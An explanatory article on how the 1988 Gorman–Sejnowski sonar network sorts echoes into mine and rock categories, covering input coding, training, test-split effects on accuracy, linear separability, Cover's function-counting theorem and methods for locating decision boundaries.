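# How a trained neural network divides its inputs into categories: the sonar mine-and-rock network

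## The sonar problem and the spaces a network works in

A neural network classifier is a program that takes a list of numbers and returns one of a fixed set of answers, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an e-mail. Its builders collect examples whose answers they already know, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers mostly match. Nobody writes the rule that connects inputs to answers. The trained network gives an answer for every list of the right length, including lists unlike any of the examples. It therefore sorts all possible inputs into categories, and learning what those categories are requires finding the boundaries between them.

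In 1988 R. Paul Gorman, of the Allied-Signal Aerospace Technology Center, and the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski published a study of a network small enough to make that search practical. The task was based on the problem of telling from a sonar echo alone whether an object on the sea floor is a mine or a rock of similar shape. Gorman and Sejnowski used a metal cylinder in place of the mine, and a roughly cylindrical rock. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Connectionist Bench (Sonar, Mines vs. Rocks)* dataset contains 208 of their echoes, 111 from the cylinder and 97 from the rock. The angle at which the sonar pulse met the target (the aspect angle) varied over 90 degrees for the cylinder and 180 degrees for the rock, so each category includes echoes from many sides of its object.

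Each record is labeled M or R. M stands for "mine", and the file of M records is named "sonar.mines", although every echo in it came off a metal cylinder.

### From an echo to 60 numbers

The sonar pulse was a chirp, a sound that rises in frequency while it lasts, so the low frequencies came back first. On a spectrogram, a chart of a sound's energy with time along one axis and frequency along the other, the echo appears as a slanting band. Gorman and Sejnowski placed 60 sampling windows along this band. Each window covers a range of frequencies over a stretch of time, and the windows for higher frequencies come later. They added up the energy in each window and scaled it to a number between 0.0 and 1.0.

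One echo thus becomes an ordered list of 60 numbers, x = (x₁, x₂, …, x₆₀). Just as three numbers fix a point in a room, these 60 numbers fix a point in a space of 60 dimensions. As in three dimensions, the distance between two points is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding numbers. Gorman and Sejnowski's data lacked detailed aspect angles, so they used this distance to group echoes that lay close together and split each group between the training set and the test set, according to the benchmark note for the data, ibiblio's *Sonar, Mines vs. Rocks*.

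The input space is the set of all possible inputs. Each input is a list of 60 numbers between 0 and 1, so the space is a 60-dimensional cube with 2⁶⁰ corners, more than a quintillion. Each of the 208 echoes is a point in this cube.

The coding also discards information. Gorman and Sejnowski tested trained human listeners on the same echoes, but ibiblio cautions that the listeners in this comparison may have relied on features of the raw signal that the 60 numbers do not preserve. Two echoes that differ only in how the energy arrives within each window map to the same point, so no network using this input can tell them apart.

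### The network

The network has 60 input units, which hold the 60 numbers, and two output units, one for "cylinder" and one for "rock". Gorman and Sejnowski put a single layer of units between the inputs and outputs, called hidden units because they are neither input nor output. They tried layers of 2, 3, 6, 12 and 24 hidden units, and a network with no hidden units, in which every input connects directly to both outputs.

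Every hidden unit and every output unit does the same two-step calculation. It first forms a weighted sum of the numbers that reach it:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Each w is the weight of one connection, positive or negative, and b is the unit's bias, which shifts the sum up or down. The unit then passes z through the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1:

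σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Suppose a unit has only two inputs, 0.9 and 0.2, with weights 3 and −4 and a bias of −1. The sum is 2.7 − 0.8 − 1 = 0.9, which the sigmoid turns into about 0.71. A sum of zero would give 0.5. In the sonar network, each hidden unit does this calculation on the 60 inputs, and each output unit then does it on the hidden units' results.

In training, the target outputs are (1, 0) for a cylinder echo and (0, 1) for a rock echo. The sigmoid's output comes close to 0 and 1 but never reaches them, so the training procedure treated any error below 0.2 as zero.

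Gorman and Sejnowski trained the sonar network by backpropagation, using slightly different update formulas from those in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), which described the method. The weights start at small random values, between −0.3 and +0.3 in the sonar network. If two hidden units began with identical weights, they would receive identical corrections and stay identical. A forward pass computes the outputs y for a training echo, and the procedure compares them with the targets d. The total error is E = ½ Σ (y − d)², summed over both outputs and all training echoes. A backward pass then uses the chain rule to find how a small change in each weight would change E. For an output unit, the error's slope with respect to the weighted sum is (y − d) · y(1 − y). For a hidden unit with output h, the procedure multiplies each output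 unit's slope by the weight connecting the two units, adds the products, and multiplies the total by h(1 − h). The slope for any single weight is the slope at the receiving unit times the activity of the sending unit. Each weight then moves a small step against its slope, Δw = −ε · ∂E/∂w, where ε sets the step size, and the cycle repeats.

### Input space, weight space and activation space

Descriptions of a network like this one refer to three different spaces, which are easy to confuse. Each echo is a point in input space, which has 60 dimensions regardless of the size of the hidden layer. Training does not move these points.

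Weight space has one dimension for each adjustable connection, so each point in it is a complete setting of the network's weights. Training moves the network through this space by adjusting the weights to reduce the error. With 12 hidden units, there are 60 × 12 + 12 × 2 = 744 connection weights. The 14 biases, which backpropagation treats as weights on an extra input fixed at 1, bring the total to 758. Training can end at a local minimum, where the error is lower than at nearby points but not the lowest possible. Rumelhart and colleagues found poor local minima only in networks with barely enough connections for their task. Their explanation was that additional connections add dimensions to weight space, which open paths around barriers that would otherwise trap training.

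A point in activation space is the response of one layer, in one particular network, to one input. A hidden layer of 12 units has a 12-dimensional activation space, and each of the 208 echoes produces one point in it. These points move during training because changing the weights changes the hidden units' responses, while the echoes' positions in input space stay fixed.

The output layer also has an activation space, a square with sides running from 0 to 1.

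### Why the two outputs divide the whole input space

The two targets are at opposite corners of the square, (1, 0) for cylinder and (0, 1) for rock. The two outputs are equal along the other diagonal, from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) describes the usual rule for turning outputs into an answer, which is to choose the category with the larger output. Here, the answer depends on which side of that diagonal the output point is on.

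The network's multiplications, additions and sigmoids work for every list of 60 numbers, so each point x in input space always produces the same pair of outputs, y₁(x) for cylinder and y₂(x) for rock. Exactly one of three cases holds for each x, since either y₁ is larger, y₂ is larger, or they tie. If a convention settles ties, for instance by counting them as "cylinder", every input belongs to exactly one category.

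A decision region is the set of inputs that get the same answer. The decision boundary is the surface between regions, where two categories tie for the highest output. A partition is a division of a space into regions that do not overlap and together fill it. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) sets out the result that, for any number of categories, a classifier's regions form a partition if it gives exactly one answer at every point in the space.

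Whether both conditions hold depends on the rule. Each output unit has its own weights, so the two outputs need not add up to 1. If a rule reports "cylinder" whenever y₁ exceeds 0.5 and "rock" whenever y₂ does, an input with outputs (0.7, 0.6) gets both answers, and one with (0.3, 0.2) gets neither. A stricter rule might report a category only when one output is above 0.8 and the other is below 0.2, and report "undecided" otherwise. That rule does give a partition, with three regions instead of two.

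*Some Insights into the Geometry and Training of Neural Networks* (2016) defines a category's region as all the points where its estimated probability equals the maximum, so a tied input belongs to both regions, and they overlap along the boundary. In most networks this overlap is too thin to matter. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) treats the boundary as a surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it, which gives the sonar network's boundary 59 dimensions. But if every weight and bias were zero, both outputs would be 0.5 for every input, and every input would be tied. With three or more categories, only a tie for the highest probability puts an input on the boundary, and *Decision Potential Surface* (2025) accordingly defines the boundary as the points where two or more classes have equal and maximal probabilities.

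A boundary must also lie between any echo in the cylinder region and any echo in the rock region. If the 60 numbers of the first echo change smoothly into those of the second, the difference y₁ − y₂ changes smoothly from positive to negative, so it passes through zero somewhere along the way.

A network with random weights sorts every input just as completely as a trained one, though its boundary has nothing to do with cylinders or rocks. The argument does not guarantee that each category has a region, since one output could exceed the other everywhere. Labbaf and colleagues add a separate assumption that every class contains at least one sample point. A region can also be in several pieces. The existence of a partition is therefore very weak evidence about what a network has learned, and the evidence has to come from where the boundary runs.

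The network classifies every possible input as a mine or a rock, even a list of 60 zeros or an echo from an oil drum, because it has no third output for "something else". So it matters which part of the space a claim about the regions covers. A boundary might be simple near the 208 echoes and quite different in the rest of the cube. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) distinguishes between the space of all possible input vectors, the neighbourhood of the training data, and the neighbourhood of points sampled near the boundary.

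Drawings of two coloured areas separated by a curve can mislead, because reducing many dimensions to two distorts distances and shapes. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, avoid this problem by measuring the distance to the boundary and its curvature directly in the high-dimensional input space.

### Churchland's smaller network

The philosopher Paul Churchland took up the sonar network, an engineering benchmark, in *On the nature of theories* (1989). The essay is on pages 59–101 of Savage's *Scientific Theories* (1990), which is now open access, and *Mind Design II* reprints it. Churchland wanted an account of concepts and theories that starts from networks of neurons instead of sentences, and he used the sonar network to illustrate it. The network's categories appear as regions of the hidden layer's activation space, each with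 a typical point that he calls a prototype.

The philosopher Matthew J. Brown, a former doctoral student of Paul Churchland, argued in "Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now" (Blog of the APA, April 2026) that Churchland's account also applies to present-day language models. Brown thinks the technical advances since the 1980s have not changed the basic kind of representation, because activity still passes through layers of units joined by weighted connections. He may be right about the mechanism, but that does not settle whether the categories found in a network with two outputs resemble those in a model with many thousands. Brown also allows that details of the account will need to change.

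Churchland calls his description a highly simplified account of the real study, and he changed the numbers. His network has 13 inputs, 7 hidden units and 2 outputs, which makes 13 × 7 + 7 × 2 = 105 weights.

| | Gorman and Sejnowski's experiments | Churchland's version |
|---|---|---|
| Input units (dimensions of input space) | 60 | 13 |
| Hidden units (dimensions of the hidden layer's activation space) | none, 2, 3, 6, 12 or 24 | 7 |
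| Output units | 2 | 2 |
| Connection weights, not counting biases | 120 to 1,488, depending on the hidden layer | 105 |

The change doesn't affect the argument about partitions, which works for any number of inputs, but it matters when comparing the number of weights with the number of echoes. A network with 105 weights has fewer weights than there are echoes in the data set. The real network with 12 hidden units, which did best on new echoes, has 744 weights, and it trained on 192 echoes in one series of experiments and 104 in the other. The smaller version therefore makes it look much harder than it was for the network to memorize its training echoes without learning anything general about cylinders and rocks. Gorman and Sejnowski's accuracy figures all come from networks with 60 inputs, and none of their networks had seven hidden units.

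## Training the sonar network and checking its accuracy

A network can classify its training echoes correctly and still fail on new ones. Gorman and Sejnowski therefore kept some of the 208 echoes out of training and used them as a test. They chose the test echoes in two ways, and the same kind of network got noticeably different scores.

### The procedure and the scores

Each training run made 300 passes over the training echoes, with a learning rate (ε in the update rule) of 2.0. The final weights depend partly on the random start, so Gorman and Sejnowski ran each experiment ten times and averaged the scores.

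The first series of experiments divided the 208 echoes at random into 13 groups of 16. A network trained on 12 groups (192 echoes) and then classified the remaining 16 echoes. Each group was the test group once. Ten starts for each of the 13 test groups made 130 training runs for each size of hidden layer.

A few of these random divisions gave poor results. According to ibiblio, this was presumably because the test set contained echoes from aspect angles that were rare in the training set. For the second series, Gorman and Sejnowski used one fixed division of 104 training and 104 test echoes, intended to give both sets a fair share of echoes from every angle.

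The table gives the percentage of correct answers in both series. The number after ± is the standard deviation. The parameters are all the weights and biases.

| Hidden units | Parameters | Random splits, training | Random splits, test | Balanced split, training | Balanced split, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 122 | 89.4 | 77.1 ± 8.3 | 79.3 | 73.1 ± 4.8 |
| 2 | 128 | 96.5 | 81.9 ± 6.2 | 96.2 | 85.7 ± 6.3 |
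| 3 | 191 | 98.8 | 82.0 ± 7.3 | 98.1 | 87.6 ± 3.0 |
| 6 | 380 | 99.7 | 83.5 ± 5.6 | 99.4 | 89.3 ± 2.4 |
| 12 | 758 | 99.8 | 84.7 ± 5.7 | 99.8 | 90.4 ± 1.8 |
| 24 | 1,514 | 99.8 | 84.5 ± 5.7 | 100.0 | 89.2 ± 1.4 |

The ±1.8 beside the best score understates the uncertainty because it covers only the variation among ten random starts, all tested on the same 104 echoes. At 90% accuracy, testing on another 104 echoes would typically shift the score by about 3 points. On the balanced split, the scores for 12 and 24 hidden units differ by only 1.2 points, or roughly one echo, which is too little to show which size is better. Choosing 12 units as the best size also relies on these same test scores, which biases the 90.4% figure slightly upward.

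### What the choice of split changes

The networks in the random-split series trained on 192 echoes and those in the balanced series on 104. The best test score was 5.7 points lower in the random-split series, even though more training examples normally help.

The explanation is probably how Gorman and Sejnowski made the balanced test half. They divided each group of nearby echoes between the two halves, so a typical test echo was similar to some echoes in the training half, probably ones from the same object at nearly the same angle.

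A nearest-neighbour classifier shows how much this matters, because it relies only on similarity to the training echoes. It has no weights to adjust, and it gives each new echo the label of the closest stored training echo. W. Duch's benchmark collection *Classification results* lists scores for this method on both designs. Its headings swap the designs' names, but the set sizes make clear which is which.

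| Method | Random splits, test | Balanced split, test |
|---|---|---|
| Network with 12 hidden units | 84.7 | 90.4 |
| Nearest neighbour, original inputs | 82.4 | 91.3 |
| Nearest neighbour, rescaled inputs | 87.7 | 96.2 |

Rescaling gives each of the 60 inputs the same average and spread, so that no input dominates the distance just because its values vary more. On the balanced split, copying the label of the closest training echo without rescaling gets 95 of the 104 test echoes right, compared with 94 for the network. With rescaling, it gets 100 right. On random splits, both versions are more than 8 percentage points less accurate, although they have far more training echoes to compare against.

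Gorman and Sejnowski reported 82.7% for a nearest-neighbour classifier, almost exactly what Duch found for the original inputs on random splits. Their figure should therefore probably be compared with the network's 84.7% rather than its 90.4%. This reduces the network's lead from 7.7 points to 2, or about four echoes out of 208.

A decade after the original study, Opper and Winther, in *Mean field methods for classification with Gaussian processes*, found a further sign that the balanced halves are not interchangeable. Their best classifiers learned from the 104 training echoes and misclassified 7.7% of the test half. They also ran a leave-one-out test within the training half, training on 103 echoes, classifying the remaining one, and repeating this for every echo. The leave-one-out error was 21 to 22%, even though the amount of training data was practically the same and they had tuned the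 method's settings to minimize this error. They called the training set "hard" and the test set "easy".

Small groups of similar echoes could produce this pattern. Suppose two echoes are nearly identical, and the clustering procedure puts one in the training half and the other in the test half. When the network is tested on the echo in the test half, it has already trained on the similar one. When the echo in the training half is left out and used for testing instead, the network hasn't trained on the similar one, because that echo is in the test half.

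So the 90.4% measures how well the network labels an echo when it has trained on very similar ones. The 84.7% measures how well it labels an echo drawn at random from the same collection, sometimes from an angle with few training examples, and is the better guide to its accuracy on a new echo from these two objects. *A Theory of the Mechanics of Information* (2025), which tests a new learning method on many data sets, reports a similar accuracy of 85.7% for this one.

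Neither score measures how well the network does at angles entirely missing from training. The record labels run in order of aspect angle, so an experimenter could test this by leaving a continuous range of records out of training. The scores also don't measure how well the network does on a second cylinder or a second rock, which would help show whether "mine" is the right name for the category.

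### The human listeners

In the 1988 study, three trained listeners each heard 100 signals drawn at random from the 208. They scored between 88% and 97%, according to ibiblio. With only 100 signals, chance alone moves a listener's score by about 3 points.

These scores are not directly comparable with the network's 90.4% because the two tests differed. The listeners may have used detail in the raw sound that the 60 numbers leave out. Their signals also came from the whole collection, while the 90.4% comes only from the 104 echoes in the balanced test half. A fair comparison would give the listeners and the network the same unseen echoes in the same form. The listeners' scores do suggest that the signals contain enough information to tell these two objects apart most of the time.

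### Whether the network needed its hidden layer

The network without hidden units has the lowest scores in the table, so the problem was probably too complicated for such a simple network.

A network without hidden units can only separate its two categories with a flat boundary. A larger weighted sum always gives a larger sigmoid output, so the cylinder output is larger than the rock output exactly when its weighted sum, z₁, is larger than the rock output's, z₂. The boundary is where the two are equal, or z₁ − z₂ = 0. This difference is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, so the points where it equals zero form a flat surface, the counterpart in 60 dimensions of a straight line on paper. Two sets of points are linearly separable if some flat surface has one set entirely on one side and the other set entirely on the other. If the cylinder and rock echoes were not linearly separable,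 no amount of training could have brought this network to 100% accuracy.

The mine and rock echoes are linearly separable. Torres-Moreno and Gordon (2009), in *An optimal linear separator for the Sonar Signals Classification task*, found a plane that separates the 104 training echoes of the balanced split, another for the 104 test echoes, and a third for all 208. They printed the weights of all three so that others can compare results. The perceptron rule, a much older method that corrects the weights after each mistake, also found separating planes for all three sets.

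The low scores without hidden units are therefore partly a failure of training. A plane that separates all 208 echoes also separates any subset of them, so 100% on the training set was possible in every run. The network reached 89.4% when trained on 192 echoes and only 79.3% when trained on 104, though the smaller set should have been easier to fit. This is possibly because 300 passes over 104 echoes correct the weights less in total than 300 passes over 192.

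The separating plane is also hard to find. Torres-Moreno and Gordon at first thought that the training half required two hidden units, and saw that one plane was enough only after tuning their algorithm more finely. The algorithm, called Minimerror, minimizes

E = ½ Σ [1 − tanh(γ / 2T)]

where γ is an echo's distance from the plane, positive on the correct side and negative on the wrong side. An echo far over on the wrong side adds 1 to the total and one far over on the right side adds almost nothing, so E is a smoothed count of mistakes. The setting T controls how wide a band around the plane has any influence. The algorithm lowers T step by step, until only the echoes nearest the plane still affect its position. In *Adaptive Learning with Binary Neurons* (2009), the same two researchers list the sonar separation among a few "extremely difficult cases" for which their standard settings were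 not enough.

Part of the difficulty is that the plane for all 208 echoes runs through a very narrow gap. Torres-Moreno and Gordon list its distance from 44 of the echoes, and more than half of these lie within 0.003 of it. Backpropagation has trouble with such gaps because the weights must grow very large. A unit's weighted sum equals the echo's distance from the unit's plane multiplied by the length of the weight vector (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). The procedure ignores errors below 0.2, so it stops correcting an output that should be 1 once that output passes 0.8, at a weighted sum of ln 4, or about 1.39. To reach that sum for an echo 0.001 from the plane, the weight vector would have to grow from a length of about 1.3 at the random start to nearly 1,400.

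A flat boundary that fits the training echoes might still predict new ones badly. The plane that Torres-Moreno and Gordon fitted to the training half classified 84 of the 104 test echoes correctly, or 80.8%. The 1988 networks scored 73.1% without hidden units and 90.4% with 12. When Torres-Moreno and Gordon swapped the training and test halves, the score was 76.9%. The planes fitted to the two halves lie at more than 60 degrees to each other, so neither half tightly constrained the boundary's direction.

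The hidden layer's advantage looks smaller on random splits. *Classification results* includes a linear support vector machine, which finds the plane with the widest gap between the categories, allowing some errors if that widens the gap. It scores 82.7% with one setting, only 2 percentage points below the network, and 76 to 77% with another.

*Photonic neuromorphic processing with coupled spiking silicon microrings* (2026) gives a stronger reason to think that a curved boundary helps. It describes a system of light-guiding rings that transforms each echo before a simple trained stage classifies it. Each trial used 130 echoes for training, 20 for validation and 58 for testing. Logistic regression, which draws a flat boundary, scored about 80% when it worked directly on the signals meant for the rings. With the rings, one configuration scored 96.9%. The exact figure is somewhat uncertain because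 this was one of many configurations tested and each test echo is worth 1.7 points, but the 17-point gap is too large to be explained by a few lucky echoes.

Gorman and Sejnowski's network did not need a hidden layer to separate the echoes, but the layer made them much easier for backpropagation to fit and probably also gave a better boundary. The network with two hidden units has only six more parameters than the one with none, yet its test score on the balanced split is 12.6 points higher. This advantage depends on the kind of unit and the training method. With hidden units that output only +1 or −1, Torres-Moreno and Gordon got a lower test error from a single unit than from two. Accuracy scores do not show what the hidden units in the 1988 network detect.

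### How surprising a separating plane is

With enough dimensions, a plane can separate points under almost any labeling, including a meaningless one. A line can always separate two points on a sheet of paper, whatever they stand for. The sonar data have 60 dimensions, so a useful check is how often a plane would separate the echoes if their labels came from coin flips.

The information theorist Thomas Cover worked on this count in the 1960s. *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) gives a short derivation for p points in N dimensions, using only planes through the origin. The points must be in general position, meaning that any N or fewer of them are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others). C(p, N) is the number of ways to label the points with two categories that such a plane can separate.

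Now add one more point. Every separable labeling of the old points allows at least one label for the new point. It allows both if one of its separating planes passes exactly through the new point, because the slightest tilt then puts the point on either side. Forcing a plane through a given point uses up one dimension of freedom, so there are C(p, N − 1) labelings of this kind. Hence

C(p + 1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N − 1)

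A single point can take either label, so C(1, N) = 2, and repeated use of the rule gives

C(p, N) = 2 × [(p−1 choose 0) + (p−1 choose 1) + … + (p−1 choose N−1)]

where (p−1 choose i) is the number of ways to pick i things out of p−1.

A plane with a bias doesn't have to pass through the origin. The formula still works if the bias is treated as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1, which raises N by one. For four points on a sheet of paper, p = 4 and N = 3, so the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 separable labelings out of 16. If the points are the corners of a square, the two exceptions are the labelings in which diagonally opposite corners share a label and the two diagonal pairs have different labels.

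For the sonar data, N is 61. With the 104 points in the balanced training half, about 96.2% of all labelings are separable. With the full set of 208 points, the share falls to about 1 in 1.5 billion. The share reaches one half at 2N points, so Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, described the capacity of such a unit as two patterns per adjustable weight. For the sonar data that capacity is 122 patterns, which is more than the training half contains but far fewer than the full set.

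If coin flips had decided the labels of the 104 training echoes, a plane could still have separated the two classes 96% of the time, so the existence of a separating plane is no evidence that the labels follow any pattern. The formula also gave good reason, long before 1988, to expect that a network without hidden units could fit this training set perfectly, so its 79.3% looks even more like a training problem.

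Planes that fit all 104 training echoes perfectly can still label a new echo differently. Cover calls a new point ambiguous if one separating plane puts it in the first category and another puts it in the second. The share of ambiguous cases, averaged over all separable labelings, is C(p, N − 1) / C(p, N). For 104 points and N = 61, this is 98%. If the labels were random, planes that agreed on every training echo could therefore disagree about almost any new one, and choosing between them would be guesswork. But the plane fitted to the training half labeled 80.8% of the test echoes correctly, so an echo's position in the input space must be related to its category.

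The plane that separates mines from rocks across all 208 echoes supports the same conclusion, since random labels would almost never allow one. The figure of 1 in 1.5 billion assumes that the echoes are in general position, which real echoes may not be. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, point out that this assumption usually fails when data concentrate on a low-dimensional structure, and they derive limits on the number of separable labelings without it. If the points span fewer than N dimensions, fewer labelings are separable, so the chance that random labels would allow such a plane is, if anything, lower than 1 in 1.5 billion.

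It is less clear how interesting the structure is. Labels assigned by coin flips would often differ between near-identical echoes, whereas in the real data neighbouring echoes tend to come from the same object. Cover notes that his analysis leaves out this kind of bunching by category. In an extreme case, the 208 echoes might form 104 tight pairs, with both members of each pair always sharing a label. Each pair would then act almost like a single point, and about 96% of the ways to label the pairs would be separable. Rotondo, Cosentino Lagomarsino and Gherardi (2019), in *Counting the learnable functions of structured data*, extend Cover's method to sets of correlated patterns broadly like these. The sonar echoes are not so neatly paired, since the nearest neighbour of an echo has the opposite label about one time in eight. But much of the improbability could come from the fact that turning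 an object slightly changes its echo only slightly, which would be true of any two objects and doesn't require a property that metal cylinders share and rocks lack.

### More parameters than echoes

The network with 12 hidden units has 758 parameters, about four for every training echo in the random-split series and more than seven in the balanced series. Even a flat boundary, with only 61 parameters, can fit nearly all random labelings of 104 points, so the larger network's 99.8% accuracy on its training echoes is almost no evidence that it learned anything general.

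The sonar scores show little sign of overfitting, in which a network with many parameters fits accidents of its training set and does worse on new examples. As the network grows from 2 hidden units to 24, the number of parameters increases twelvefold, and test accuracy rises and then levels off. Torres-Moreno and Gordon similarly found that, across a set of standard classification problems, networks trained until no errors remained predicted new examples as well as smaller networks stopped early.

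Part of the reason may be that training did not use all the freedom that 758 parameters allow. The weights started near zero and training ran for a fixed 300 passes, so it explored only a small part of weight space. The ten random starts also ended with rather similar test scores on the balanced split. Networks with similar scores can still have different boundaries, however. Two networks that each get 94 of the 104 test echoes right can disagree on as many as 20 of them, and they can disagree much more widely in the rest of the cube, where there are no echoes to test them on.

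## Computing the boundary between the categories

A trained network's weights determine its boundary exactly. For an input x, let D(x) be the mine output's weighted sum minus the rock output's. The network classifies x as a mine when D(x) is positive, and the boundary is where D(x) = 0.

Without hidden units, that boundary is flat. With n hidden units, D is a weighted sum of their responses:

D(x) = a₁h₁(x) + a₂h₂(x) + … + aₙhₙ(x) + c

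Here hⱼ(x) is the response of hidden unit j, aⱼ is its weight to the mine output minus its weight to the rock output, and c is the difference between the two output biases.

Each hidden unit's response depends on the inputs only through its own weighted sum. The points where that sum is zero form a flat surface, on which the response is 0.5. The response changes only as the input moves toward or away from this surface, going from near 0 on one side to near 1 on the other. Each hidden unit therefore adds a soft step to D of height aⱼ, which can be positive or negative.

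A longer weight vector makes a sharper step. The response climbs from 0.1 to 0.9 over a distance of about 4.4 divided by the vector's length. At the sonar network's random start, that length is about 1.3, so the climb takes 3.3 units, more than two fifths of the cube's longest diagonal. Steps this gentle add up to a nearly flat boundary. As the weights grow, the steps sharpen and the boundary can bend.

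If the steps were perfectly sharp, D would be constant between the flat surfaces, and each cell they cut out of the input space would belong entirely to one category. In d dimensions, n flat surfaces in general position make

1 + n + (n choose 2) + … + (n choose d)

cells. When n is no larger than d, this equals 2ⁿ. The 12 hidden units of the sonar network would thus cut its 60-dimensional space into 4,096 cells, some of them possibly outside the cube. At least 3,888 of the cells would contain none of the 208 echoes. The network's answer in an empty cell comes from step heights that training adjusted to fit echoes in other cells.

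### A worked example with two inputs

A network with two inputs is small enough to work out by hand. Both inputs lie between 0 and 1, so the input space is a square. Let s = x₁ + x₂. The two hidden units are

h₁ = σ(20(s − 0.6)) and h₂ = σ(20(s − 1.4))

and the two outputs are

mine = σ(10(h₁ − h₂) − 5) and rock = 1 − mine

The steps lie along two parallel diagonal lines, s = 0.6 and s = 1.4. The mine output is larger than the rock output when the mine output exceeds 0.5. This happens when 10(h₁ − h₂) − 5 is positive, that is, when h₁ − h₂ > 0.5.

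Near the corner (0, 0), both hidden units are close to 0, so their difference is too small and the answer is "rock". Past s = 0.6, h₁ is close to 1 while h₂ is still close to 0, and the answer is "mine". Past s = 1.4, h₂ is also close to 1 and cancels h₁, so the answer is "rock" again.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | s | h₁ | h₂ | 10(h₁ − h₂) − 5 | Mine output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.2) | 0.4 | 0.018 | 0.000 | −4.82 | 0.008 | rock |
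| (0.3, 0.3) | 0.6 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.00 | 0.500 | tie |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1.0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 4.99 | 0.993 | mine |
| (0.9, 0.9) | 1.8 | 1.000 | 1.000 | −5.00 | 0.007 | rock |

The tie at (0.3, 0.3) is not quite exact, because h₂ is about 0.0000001 there instead of zero. The true boundary is at s ≈ 0.60000002, with its mirror image just below 1.4.

The mine category is the band 0.6 < s < 1.4, which covers 64% of the square. The rock category consists of two triangles in opposite corners, each covering 18%. No path within the rock region joins them, because any continuous path from one to the other must cross the line s = 1, where the mine output is 0.993. The hidden responses are near (0, 0) in one triangle and near (1, 1) in the other, although the network classifies both as rock.

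### Linear regions

Many present-day networks replace the sigmoid with the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns max(0, z). A ReLU is off, returning 0, on one side of its flat surface. On the other side it is on and returns the weighted sum itself. One ReLU is enough to reproduce the band:

D(x) = (s − 0.6) − 2 · max(0, s − 1)

Below s = 1 the ReLU is off, so D = s − 0.6, which is zero at s = 0.6. Above s = 1 it is on, so D = 1.4 − s, which is zero at s = 1.4. *DeepShare* (2025) includes a proof that one ReLU and any number of linear hidden units can produce either no boundary in a plane or one of three kinds: a single line, two parallel lines, or a line with one bend.

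This network divides its input space into two linear regions and computes a single linear function within each. The regions meet at s = 1, in the middle of the mine band. Crossing that line changes the slope of D but not its sign, so the answer stays the same.

The same reasoning works for any number of ReLUs and layers. For a fixed set of active units, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so it computes a single linear function. All inputs with the same on/off pattern satisfy the same linear inequalities, one for each hidden unit, so they fill a polyhedron.

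Gaines and Bi (2026) explain in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* that the surface on which a unit in a later layer switches bends wherever it crosses the surface of an earlier unit, because the later unit's inputs change there. The later unit's surface can also cross itself or split into separate parts. In their two-input example, three first-layer units cut the plane into seven regions. The switching line of one second-layer unit bends into a ring and splits six of these regions, making 13.

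They also trained networks on points from three clusters and counted every linear region. A network with four inputs and one hidden layer of 16 units had 2,517, the number given by the formula for flat surfaces. Networks with two layers of 16 units had about 42,000 on average, and those with four layers had about 624,000. If each cluster is one category, a category in the two-layer network contains about 14,000 linear regions on average. Decision regions usually contain many linear regions because a new linear region begins wherever any hidden unit switches, but a new decision region begins only where a different output becomes the largest.

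Within one linear region of a two-category network, D is linear, so the region contains either one flat piece of the boundary or none, unless D is zero throughout and every point is tied. These pieces join at creases to form the whole boundary. In *Exact Count of Boundary Pieces of ReLU Classifiers*, Piwek, Klukowski and Hu (2023) counted the pieces for a two-input network trained on 300 points per category. After ordinary training, the boundary had 491 pieces and test accuracy was 99.65%. Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to fool it, gave 254 pieces and 100% accuracy. Across their experiments, the number of boundary pieces showed little relation to the total number of linear regions.

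The architecture alone also does not determine how many linear regions a trained network has. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity Saturation*, trained small networks of fixed size on randomly labeled points. As they added points, the trained networks had markedly fewer linear regions in the area where the points lay. In the hardest cases, networks that showed this drop often also failed to form a useful boundary.

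The 1988 sonar network has no linear regions in this strict sense because its sigmoids curve everywhere.

### Finding the boundary when there are too many inputs to draw

With 60 inputs, nobody can draw the boundary, and listing every linear region soon becomes impractical. Gaines and Bi stopped at 8 million regions for a network with only eight inputs. Other methods cover only part of the boundary, and each can give a wrong impression of the rest.

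**Searching along a line.** If the network classifies one input as rock and another as mine, D must pass through zero somewhere on the line between them. To find the crossing, we classify the midpoint, keep the half whose ends get different answers, and repeat. For example, (0.2, 0.2) is rock and (0.5, 0.5) is mine. Their midpoint, (0.35, 0.35), is mine, so the crossing lies in the lower half. The next midpoint, (0.275, 0.275), is rock, so the crossing lies between that point and (0.35, 0.35). Ten halvings shrink the interval to about a thousandth of its original length.

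This search finds only one crossing even if the line has several, and it cannot start if both ends get the same answer. For example, the line from (0.2, 0.2) to (0.9, 0.9) starts and ends in rock but crosses the boundary twice. For a ReLU network, Qi and colleagues use an exact method that splits the line, layer by layer, at every point where a hidden unit switches on or off. D is linear within each piece and can change sign at most once there, so checking every piece finds every crossing. The number of pieces is at most the product of (width + 1) over the layers, which is 13 for one layer of 12 units and 289 for two layers of 16. The method gives no information about points off the line.

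A line in an arbitrary direction usually doesn't cross the boundary at the point nearest the starting input. Moving from (0.2, 0.2) in the x₁ direction alone reaches the boundary after a distance of 0.2, but the nearest boundary point, (0.3, 0.3), is about 0.14 away. The gradient of D points in the direction D rises fastest, so a search for the nearest crossing can follow the gradient from the rock side or its opposite from the mine side.

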